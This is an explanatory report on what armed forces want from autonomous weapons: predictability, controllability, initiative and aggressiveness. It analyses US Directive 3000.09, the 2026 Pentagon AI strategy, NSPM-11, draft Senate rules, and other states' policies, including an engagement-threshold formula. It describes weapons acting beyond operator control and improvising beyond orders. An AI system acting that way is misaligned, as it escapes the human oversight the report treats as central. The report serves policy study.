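# What Armed Forces Ask of Autonomous Systems: Predictability or Aggressiveness

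## What predictability, control, initiative and aggressiveness mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (use force on) targets without further action by an operator. Simple versions have existed for a long time, such as landmines and the guns that a warship's crew can leave on automatic to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones may carry cameras and machine-learning software, and some can search a wide area without anyone steering them.

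The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the laws of war and wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. A human operator watches almost all of them in real time and can step in. The ICRC also sees a recent trend towards loosening those limits.

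Where that trend leads depends on what armed forces want. They may insist on machines whose behaviour they can foresee and stop, because a weapon that surprises its own side is a liability. Or they may prefer machines that attack readily and continue without instructions, because hesitation can lose battles. Each preference combines several properties, and a machine can have some of them without the others.

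### Three classes of weapon autonomy

Much of the public debate borrows its definitions from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive better known as Directive 3000.09. The US government now calls the department the Department of War.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank. The system may also find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot, and home in on the target. A missile that locks on to its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in front of the seeker when it switches on.

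An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets after activation. An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous weapon system that attacks unless the operator watching it halts the engagement.

People outside the Pentagon tend to describe autonomous weapons by the human's place in a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches semi-autonomous weapons to a "human in the loop", supervised ones to a "human on the loop" and fully autonomous ones to a "human out of the loop", though Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the match is only rough. The loop phrases are also not policy terms. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies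 (CSIS), noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text does not use it either. The standard in that text is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack.

A weapon's class does not show how much control people have over it in practice. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), effective supervision requires that the operator have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a radio link or physical switch with which to do so. Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before a supervising operator could deactivate the system. The classes also describe only the weapon, but the important choice may now be made elsewhere. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, picks targets and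 decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. An ordinary guided missile used with such software would be classed as semi-autonomous, even if the person who nominally selected its target only accepted the software's choice.

### Predictability and its neighbours

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), a White House order on AI in national security, defines four relevant properties. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.

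Predictability is how well those responsible for a system can foresee what it will do in given conditions. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, measure it by how well people can say in advance what an AI system will do. They apply this measure to correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones, so a system that is always right can still be unpredictable. The ICRC distinguishes a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the system works, from a broad sense, knowing what will result from switching it on.

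The ICRC uses the landmine as an example of a weapon that is reliable but not predictable. A landmine goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and its mechanism is well understood, so it is reliable and, in the narrow sense, predictable. It is unpredictable in the broader sense because nobody knows who will step on it or when. A weapon can also be predictable but unreliable. For example, gunners with old shells may know that one in five will not explode and where the rest will land.

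The other properties separate just as easily:

- An image recogniser that finds tanks on dry summer ground, as its specification requires, and misses them under snow is reliable but not robust.
- A radar-hunting drone that keeps working after jamming cuts its radio link is robust but, from that moment, not controllable.
- A camera turret whose learned software marks targets that its operator could not have guessed, but which waits for the operator's consent to fire, is controllable but not predictable.
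- A drone that engineers have trained to prefer radar trucks and keep away from houses is steerable. If it flies with no link home, it is not controllable.
- A general-purpose model from an outside supplier may be the other way round: officers can log what it does and switch it off, but they may have little means of changing the habits it acquired in training.

A weapon could have all four of the White House's properties and still leave its commander unable to say whom it will strike. Controllability makes up for some of this if the operator can correct the weapon before it fires. The other remedy is to restrict the situations in which the weapon is used. The ICRC stresses that predictability depends on the environment and the task as well as the machine, and that limits on area, time and type of target increase it. For example, the same gun is more predictable over empty sea than beside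 a town.

### Initiative and aggressiveness

Events can make orders obsolete, and armies have long dealt with this through mission command, a doctrine that the US Army and many allied armies follow. A commander states the purpose of an operation and the result it should bring about, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The statement of purpose is called the commander's intent. For example, a captain may be ordered to hold a hill so that a convoy can pass below it. If the convoy takes another road, the captain should see that the hill no longer matters and go to cover the other road. The captain would then be showing initiative, which means acting on one's own judgment, beyond explicit instructions, to serve a commander's aim.

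In Directive 3000.09, intent only limits what a weapon may do, whereas it also gives the captain licence to improvise. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete its engagement within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

Aggressiveness is readiness to attack, and people use the word in at least three senses. It can mean a low engagement threshold, so that the system attacks on weak evidence, a high tempo, with little time between detecting something and shooting at it, or acceptance of risk to the machine. A landmine has about the lowest possible threshold but no tempo, since it may wait for years. A warship's automatic gun fires within seconds, but its crew can restrict it to objects with the speed and course of a missile. A loitering munition, a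 flying bomb that circles until it finds a target, destroys itself in every attack, but its makers can still require a close match before it dives.

### The engagement threshold

A little algebra makes the first sense of aggressiveness exact. Let p be the probability that an object is a valid target. Let a wrongful attack cost W and a missed target cost M, in some common unit, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, because it goes wrong only when the target is invalid. Holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

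pM > (1 − p)W

Adding pW to both sides gives p(M + W) > W, and so

p > W/(W + M)

The right-hand side is the engagement threshold. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed target (W = 9M), the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equally bad (W = M), it is 0.5. If a missed target is four times as bad (W = M/4), it is 0.2. Attacks that only just clear the threshold are wrong one time in ten when it is 0.9 and four times in five when it is 0.2.

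The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to M, which varies with the setting. For a ship under missile attack, M is the loss of the ship and its crew. Over empty sea, W is a burst of wasted ammunition, so a very low threshold is sensible. If the same gun is under an airliner's route, W is enormous. The software can estimate p from its sensors, but people have to supply W and M, and W may depend on facts that the sensors do not register. For example, an anti-radar weapon homes on a radio signal, and the ICRC observes that its user does not know whether there are civilians near the radar.

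The formula also assumes that p is accurate. Suppose a recogniser assigns 0.95 to objects that are valid targets only 70 percent of the time. Even if a force sets a cautious threshold of 0.9, three in ten of its attacks on those objects will be against invalid targets.

A threshold of 1, which lets a weapon fire only at complete certainty, makes sense only if missing a target does no harm. The Department of Defense rejects that position in its definition of failure, where minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not "never engaging targets". The department doesn't specify what level is acceptable, which in effect leaves the ratio open. The law of armed conflict adds its own limits, and a deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful whatever the value of M.

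Aggressiveness and predictability are not opposite ends of one scale, because the threshold sets how readily a system attacks, while predictability depends on whether people can foresee the attack. A force can want both. The ship's gun over open sea is aggressive and predictable, since its crew knows that it will fire at anything fast and inbound. A drone with a threshold of 0.95 and an opaque recogniser is cautious and unpredictable, since it rarely attacks but nobody can tell in advance what will set it off. Predictability conflicts more sharply with initiative, because when a commander leaves a decision to the machine, the orders don't show what it will do.

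### The scattered tank formation

In an example from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance spots a particular formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At launch, this was a semi-autonomous attack on a specific target group. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, and whether the commander who approved the first attack would be responsible for an unlawful second one.

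A predictable swarm would follow a rule that its planners had written and tested for this event, such as flying home if the formation has broken up, or attacking every tank of that model inside a two-kilometre square for the next ten minutes. The commander can foresee the process under both rules but the result only under the first, because the second leaves open which tanks the swarm will hit and what stands next to them. The second rule also turns the swarm into something close to an autonomous weapon, since a model of tank is not a specific target group. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reports a similar disagreement among lawyers over whether the "specific military objective" that the law requires can be a class of targets or, for autonomous weapons, must be one specific target.

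A controllable swarm would show its operator that the formation had gone, then circle while it waited for a new selection or a recall. This works while the link holds and the operator has time to make sense of the pictures. If the enemy jams the link, the swarm falls back on its default behavior, which the commander needs to be able to predict.

A swarm with initiative would choose its actions to serve the purpose of the attack. If the commander wanted to keep the tanks from a bridge until nightfall, the swarm might pursue the two still driving towards it and ignore the ones hiding in the woods. It might attack their fuel trucks, which nobody had selected as targets. It might also return without attacking, because scattering had already delayed the tanks long enough. Initiative can therefore lead to fewer attacks as well as more, and in each of these cases the commander would learn what the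 swarm had decided only afterwards.

Aggressiveness is a separate setting on all three swarms. Suppose the software gives a probability of 0.6 that a warm shape under the trees is one of the tanks and not a tractor or a friendly vehicle. Let W be the loss from a wrongful attack and M the loss from missing a tank. If W = 9M, attacking has an expected loss of 0.4 × 9M = 3.6M and holding fire has one of 0.6M, so the swarm should hold. If W = M, the expected loss from attacking falls to 0.4M, and the swarm should attack. A low pass that identified the shape would reduce the expected loss by 0.6M in the first case and 0.4M in the second. A commander who is more worried about wrongful attacks therefore has more reason to risk a drone for a closer look, so aggressiveness in the sense of risking the machine can serve restraint in the use of force.

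### Stated and revealed demand

Armed forces and their governments state what they want in directives, strategies and memoranda. The White House, for instance, wants every AI system that US national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Forces also reveal what they want through what they pay for, what they reward in tests, and how their units set and use their weapons. These actions can favor predictability more or less than the official documents do.

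Just Security describes cases of both kinds. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. That is more human control than the design needs. By contrast, the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that went into use in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can reportedly select and attack targets with no operator involved. Other cases are unclear. The Turkish firm STM says that a human operator fully performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on the drone's use in Libya that it had attacked without an operator, which STM disputes.

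What a force does is better evidence of what it wants than what it says, but the same conduct can have different motives. A force may keep an operator in charge because it values control or because the software is not yet good enough, and Just Security acknowledges that policies of restraint often follow from technical limits. It may let a drone choose its own targets because it wants initiative or because jamming would otherwise make the drone useless. Manufacturers describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The best evidence comes from cases where a force gives something up. For example, a unit that accepts slower attacks and more missed targets to keep a human veto shows that it wants control, while one that switches off a working veto when the link is good shows that it wants something else more.

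## What United States directives require

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main public statement of US policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original in November 2012. Department directives come up for renewal every ten years, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, signed the current version in January 2023. The directive binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the department's agencies, but it is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

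The directive's central aim is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense applies it to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided missiles that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, the clearest example of a weapon whose victims nobody can predict. It also excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. The exclusion of non-weapons may become more important, since Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

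### The clauses on design and testing

The best-known clause requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not by itself require predictability or controllability. An operator can exercise judgment during an attack by watching and vetoing, which requires a controllable weapon. A commander can also exercise it beforehand by deciding where and when to release the weapon, but that judgment is only as good as the commander's forecast of what the weapon will do. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. His *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) notes that the 2023 revision kept the phrase and that changing it would have been very significant, given its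 place in American diplomacy.

The testing clause requires predictability. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, until there is "sufficient confidence" that it will function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Such adversaries change their methods after seeing the weapon at work, for example by putting out decoys, so a target recogniser that copes only with last year's camouflage should fail the tests. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which is unplanned behaviour that appears only when parts of the system interact with each other or with their surroundings. After the first round of operational testing, any change to the system requires new tests to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features, which is a heavy burden for a weapon whose software changes every few weeks.

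One part of the testing rules comes closer to steerability. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data, and must show before fielding that this can be done fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found in service. A related clause requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust" to minimize failures, but robustness alone does not make a weapon predictable or stoppable.

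The limits on the time and area of an engagement make the weapon more predictable by narrowing the situations it can encounter. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field weapons unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could in principle intend a search of several days over a whole district.

A weapon that cannot keep to those limits must either break off or ask the operator for more input. Breaking off is a default that a commander can foresee, so it makes the weapon more predictable. Asking for input keeps the weapon under the operator's control but needs a working link. If the tanks have scattered and the plan no longer fits, the weapon may not work out for itself what the commander would now want. This clause shows more directly than any other that the department does not want machines to improvise.

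The interface clause addresses controllability by requiring that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The directive also requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, which is predictability in the ICRC's narrow sense of knowing how a system works. Weapons that use AI must also meet five ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

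It is unclear how far this obliges designers to build a way to stop a weapon after launch. The interface clause covers procedures and displays but does not require every munition to carry a radio. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system also includes weapons that no operator can override. A loitering munition with no link to its operator could probably satisfy the interface clause, but it seems unlikely to satisfy the "governable" principle unless the ability to disengage can reside in the munition's own software.

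### The senior review

Most of these clauses describe a good design but do not specify who can reject a weapon. The senior review requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, when a program moves beyond early design, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research and engineering for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

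At the first stage, the officials must verify that the design and plans leave room for human judgment, keep the weapon within its limits of time and area, account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and include adequate testing. At the second stage, they look for demonstrated results, including trained operators and a way to detect when field conditions no longer match test conditions. Both stages include a legal review. A permanent working group advises the officials but does not make the decisions.

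Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the weapons select objects and not people as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as some electronic attack does

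In the first three cases an operator either selects the targets or supervises the weapon, so a program avoids the extra scrutiny by promising that its weapon is controllable. How much that promise means depends on how people read the exemptions. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave an example in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*. A robot dog that carries supplies into enemy territory could come under attack, so the army could give it an autonomous cannon for self-defense without asking the senior officials. If the robot wandered near a tank formation, it could then fight the tanks, which count as objects even though they have crews inside. In Kallenborn's view, the exemption depends heavily on what counts as "defending".

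The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The weapon would still have to meet the directive's design and testing requirements, which are set out separately, but nobody outside its own program and service would necessarily check the test results before soldiers used it.

The timing of the reviews leaves another gap. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. The definition of fielding also excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments". Troops can therefore have a weapon for a long time before the second review is due, as long as the military is still experimenting with it.

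### What changed in 2023

The reissue changed several of the directive's operative clauses, in different directions. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that it brought clarity rather than substantial change, which is fair for the definitions but not for those clauses.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of tests | "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | provide "sufficient confidence" that they do | looser |
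| Limits on an engagement | time | time, area and other relevant conditions | tighter |
| Understanding the technology | no such rule | relevant personnel can audit and explain it | tighter |
| Modified weapons | no guidance on which changes matter | new review after substantial changes to algorithms, missions, targets, setting or expected countermeasures | tighter |
| Supervised defensive weapons | only at sites and on platforms with people present | supervisors may be elsewhere, and the weapons may guard uncrewed vehicles | looser |
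| Request for a waiver | three officials together | any one of four officials | looser |
| Legal review | outside the waiver's reach | no such exception, though a separate clause still requires the review | looser on paper |

The requirements that became stricter mostly concern predictability: where a weapon may fight, how well people understand it, and whether it still matches what was approved. The requirements that were relaxed mostly concern who has to be present and who has to agree.

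The revision also dropped a rule about lost communications. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed so that they would not select and attack targets after losing their link unless an authorised operator had already chosen those targets. The rule helped make weapons predictable and was unusually easy to test, since an engineer could cut the link and watch what happened. The 2023 text has no equivalent rule, and communications trouble appears only in a list of possible causes of failure.

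The current rules no longer include an explicit instruction on how an ordinary semi-autonomous drone should behave when it loses contact with its operator. The change matters less than it may seem for a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed, because its autonomous mode means it needs the senior review. Under the 2012 rules, it would also have fallen outside the exempt class and gone to the same kind of panel. The general rule on limits partly replaces the missing instruction. A drone that cannot finish within its commander's intent must stop or ask, and with no link it can only stop. But that rule applies only if the drone's software can tell that it has gone beyond what the commander intended.

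The rules for supervised defences have changed more. Under the 2012 directive, people were on the site or ship that an exempt weapon defended, and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, the supervisor can be elsewhere, connected by a network. As Breaking Defense points out, if that network fails, the remote operator can't see what is happening or give orders, and the weapon may still fire. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot air defence launchers did in 2003. The department has accepted weaker control where missing a target could do great harm.

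### What the directive does not forbid

"The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz said in 2023. With senior approval, the department may build an autonomous weapon that attacks people, or one that no operator can recall. The directive also does not rule out a low engagement threshold, since it leaves the people who approve and use the weapon to decide how much risk is acceptable.

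In April 2021 General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, said that current policy required a human to be part of the decision to use lethal force against another human. The directive contained no such requirement, and CSIS cited his remark as an example of how widely people misread it. The misreading may have restrained some programs more than the text did.

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, makes the fullest case that the directive is too weak. It and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want bans on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the directive, both kinds need only the required approvals or a waiver. The directive also covers only one department, so the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in armed drone operations,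 is exempt. No government-wide rule covers border control or policing. Within the department, the directive does not settle what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides.

Some of Human Rights Watch's objections to the 2023 wording are less persuasive. The group notes that the revision deleted several references to "control", a word that US diplomats have resisted in international talks. An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The revision kept the duties that make a weapon controllable, such as providing deactivation procedures and ending an engagement that exceeds its limits. Its new definition of "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, although Human Rights Watch fears that it covers only attacks on the wrong target.

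Defenders of the directive answer that a usable procedure is worth more than a ban the department would never adopt. The 2012 version required a review without explaining how to begin one, and Scharre told Breaking Defense that the revision adds "the mechanics to actually execute" it. Acquisition officials must now ensure that programs record why a weapon does not need review, which makes it harder for one to go unexamined. A design that ignores bystanders or cannot end an engagement should fail at the first stage, before the department has spent heavily on it.

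Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association described the same clarity as "a green light to commanders and project managers", who now know which criteria they must meet. The two descriptions are compatible, because a clear procedure can speed up safe designs and also stop unsafe ones if reviewers are willing to reject them.

There is very little evidence on how the directive's senior review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no program had the features that trigger the review, or those that did had received waivers. Officials have since declined to discuss individual weapons, including in a reply to DefenseScoop for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). So for roughly its first seven years the review apparently neither approved nor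 rejected anything. It may still have restrained programs, if managers kept a human in charge of target selection to avoid an obscure procedure that ends with three senior officials. In that case, making the procedure easier removes some of the restraint, and more depends on standards that the reviewers apply in private. The critics are right that the directive does not guarantee restraint. Its defenders can point to a reasonable set of review questions, but not to a public case of a weapon failing the review.

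### The AI strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) on January 9. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment. In AI research, the word usually means that a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If Hegseth meant this, he is accepting less predictable machines in order to get them sooner, but he may have meant agreement among offices.

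Hegseth's memo lists test and evaluation, and certification, among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with contracting and hiring rules. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in these areas, including testing, "are now treated as operational risks". The department's AI office must measure how quickly the strategy's lead projects deploy their systems, but the memo does not order it to count failures or unintended engagements. Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. If a weapon used such a model, that schedule would leave little time for the retesting that Directive 3000.09 requires after a change.

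The memo never mentions the directive. Read literally, though, it could let the board waive the directive's testing clauses as well as its senior review, because the directive is policy and not statute. That power would be much broader than the directive's own waiver, which requires an urgent military need and the deputy secretary's consent. Hegseth also wants the department to judge its success through "continuous field experimentation", with AI in operators' hands and feedback within days. The fielding review does not cover experiments.

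The memo's emphasis on speed is mostly about how fast the department adopts software, and none of it is a request for weapons that attack more readily. Hegseth does want a "more lethal" force, and one of the strategy's seven lead projects will develop AI agents for uses that run "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". But while the memo is good evidence that the leadership will give up some assurance to have AI sooner, it is much weaker evidence that the leadership wants machines that show initiative or have a low engagement threshold.

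### NSPM-11 and the missing update

President Trump signed NSPM-11 five months later, on June 5. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The same memorandum requires agencies to ensure that every AI system they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to prioritize research on those four properties. It also sets a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI for national security and calls for plans for a dedicated test range.

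These demands can coexist if better test methods make approval faster. They conflict when a system is ready before the evidence about it is available. The memorandum has no rule for that case, but Hegseth's strategy has one that favours speed.

Predictability is not one of the four properties, although reliability and steerability support it. Controllability is also political here, because commanders must be able to correct the system and the White House is protecting their authority against companies as well as malfunctions. The memorandum directs agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling or altering a system that the forces depend on, and it calls for AI that respects "the chain of command".

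NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. It also ordered annual reviews after that, which, as CSIS notes, puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Congressional Democrats worried that the rewrite would weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and a search in early December found no public text. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a version it has not released. Until a new text appears, outsiders can check the department's conduct only against the 2023 version.

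### The Senate's attempt to put the rules into law

Congress could settle some of this by statute. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that most of the language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

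The committee keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to specify what it requires. Weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or terminate, with a fail-safe that enables manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Nearly all of these requirements concern controllability, and they go further than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons without supervision if senior officials approve. A munition that flies beyond radio range might not comply, depending on how strictly the department interpreted the requirements.

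Other provisions serve predictability. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses for reviewers to learn from. Its operational test office would have to ensure that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, which restores "ensure", the stronger verb that the department dropped in 2023. But the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, which suggests that the department does not want more evidence about how its weapons behave.

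The draft would also write the senior review into law, which would prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it, because the board can waive only non-statutory requirements. The draft's only outright prohibition is on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee otherwise supports the build-up. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and proposes a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, for which the Pentagon was setting near-term deadlines in early December, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

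The House version instructs the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves most of the substance to the department. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by October 15 the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. The two chambers have to agree on a single text before any of this can become law. It is unclear where the bill stood in early December, so the Senate's provisions are best treated as a proposal.

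## What other armed forces write into policy

Few governments have published anything as specific as Directive 3000.09. Britain comes closest, with mandatory internal rules on military AI. NATO and India have published principles, while China and Russia have set out their positions mainly in papers for diplomats. Israel and Ukraine appear to have no public directive of this kind, so their delegates' statements at the United Nations are the best guide to their policy. Almost all of these governments endorse human control, but they disagree about what a person must be able to do to a weapon and whether that ability must last after launch.

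### Britain, NATO and India

The British Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, better known as JSP 936, in November 2024. It turns five principles the ministry announced in 2022 into duties for staff: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. "Understanding" is the closest to predictability, because it requires the relevant people to adequately understand an AI system and its outputs.

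British project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems, and riskier systems need approval from higher up. Ministers approve the most serious cases, senior bodies at the centre of the ministry approve the next level, and individual commands can approve the rest. Each command also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether the command follows the rules. In the United States, a weapon's class determines whether senior officials review it. The British scheme is based on risk and covers all military AI, so software that recommends targets could need a minister's approval even though it is not a weapon.

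The ministry's 2022 policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision, but it can also mean setting the system's limits in advance. The ministry gave the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. In such cases, a British commander can comply with the policy without being able to stop the weapon, provided the limits were sensible, so Britain relies on the weapon being predictable rather than controllable.

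NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability requires appropriate interaction between people and machines, the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system misbehaves. Detection matters most in practice, because an operator who hasn't noticed a fault won't know to switch the system off. NATO does not specify who must notice, or how quickly. The principles are political commitments, and each ally decides how to apply them to its own weapons.

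In October 2024, India's armed forces received the *Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* framework, developed by the state's defence research organisation. It has five headings: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, said at the launch that AI systems had to work as desired and also withstand attacks by an adversary. The framework is aimed mostly at people who build and test systems, and human control is not one of its headings. India's military asks for dependable machines, but India has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

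### China and Russia

China's diplomats have supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2018, but they define these weapons so narrowly that the ban would forbid very little. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China called a weapon "unacceptable" if it had five features: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its operation, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves by itself beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would exclude any weapon with a working off switch and cover only weapons that armed forces would have little reason to buy. The same paper describes "acceptable" weapons as ones that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. This standard is more demanding, but China did not propose a way to check it.

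Theorists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expect war to become "intelligentized", meaning that AI will shape most of what happens on the battlefield. China's 2019 defence white paper described such warfare as "on the horizon". Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College has written of a battlefield "singularity", after which human minds can no longer keep up with the tempo of combat and commanders have to hand many decisions to machines. This is a forecast rather than an order, and PLA authors disagree with one another. But unlike the diplomatic papers, it presents speed as an advantage that China must not leave to its enemies.

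Many Chinese defence researchers have also doubted that the PLA has the data, networks and testing needed to field dependable AI, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These articles are better evidence of a military interest in predictability than anything China has submitted to the UN, because the researchers were writing for Chinese colleagues and had no foreign audience to reassure. They may still have overstated the problem, since researchers often want funding to fix the gaps they identify.

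Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons that use AI in 2022, and Russian diplomats described it to the UN experts the following year. The concept keeps people responsible for such weapons. Russian papers have listed familiar means of control, including limits on targets, time and area and the ability to deactivate a system, but Russia rejects any outside standard. At a September 2026 preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law but said each state should decide its "specific forms and methods". The delegate also saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does.

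### "Predictable" in the UN draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024. SIPRI describes it as covering topics from a working definition of the weapons to accountability for their use.

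An earlier version of this draft required states to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. That clause was gone by January 2026, when Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for its return. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) still included part of the requirement in different words. It would have required users to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, partly by limiting its targets, its time and area of operation, and the number of attacks it could make on its own.

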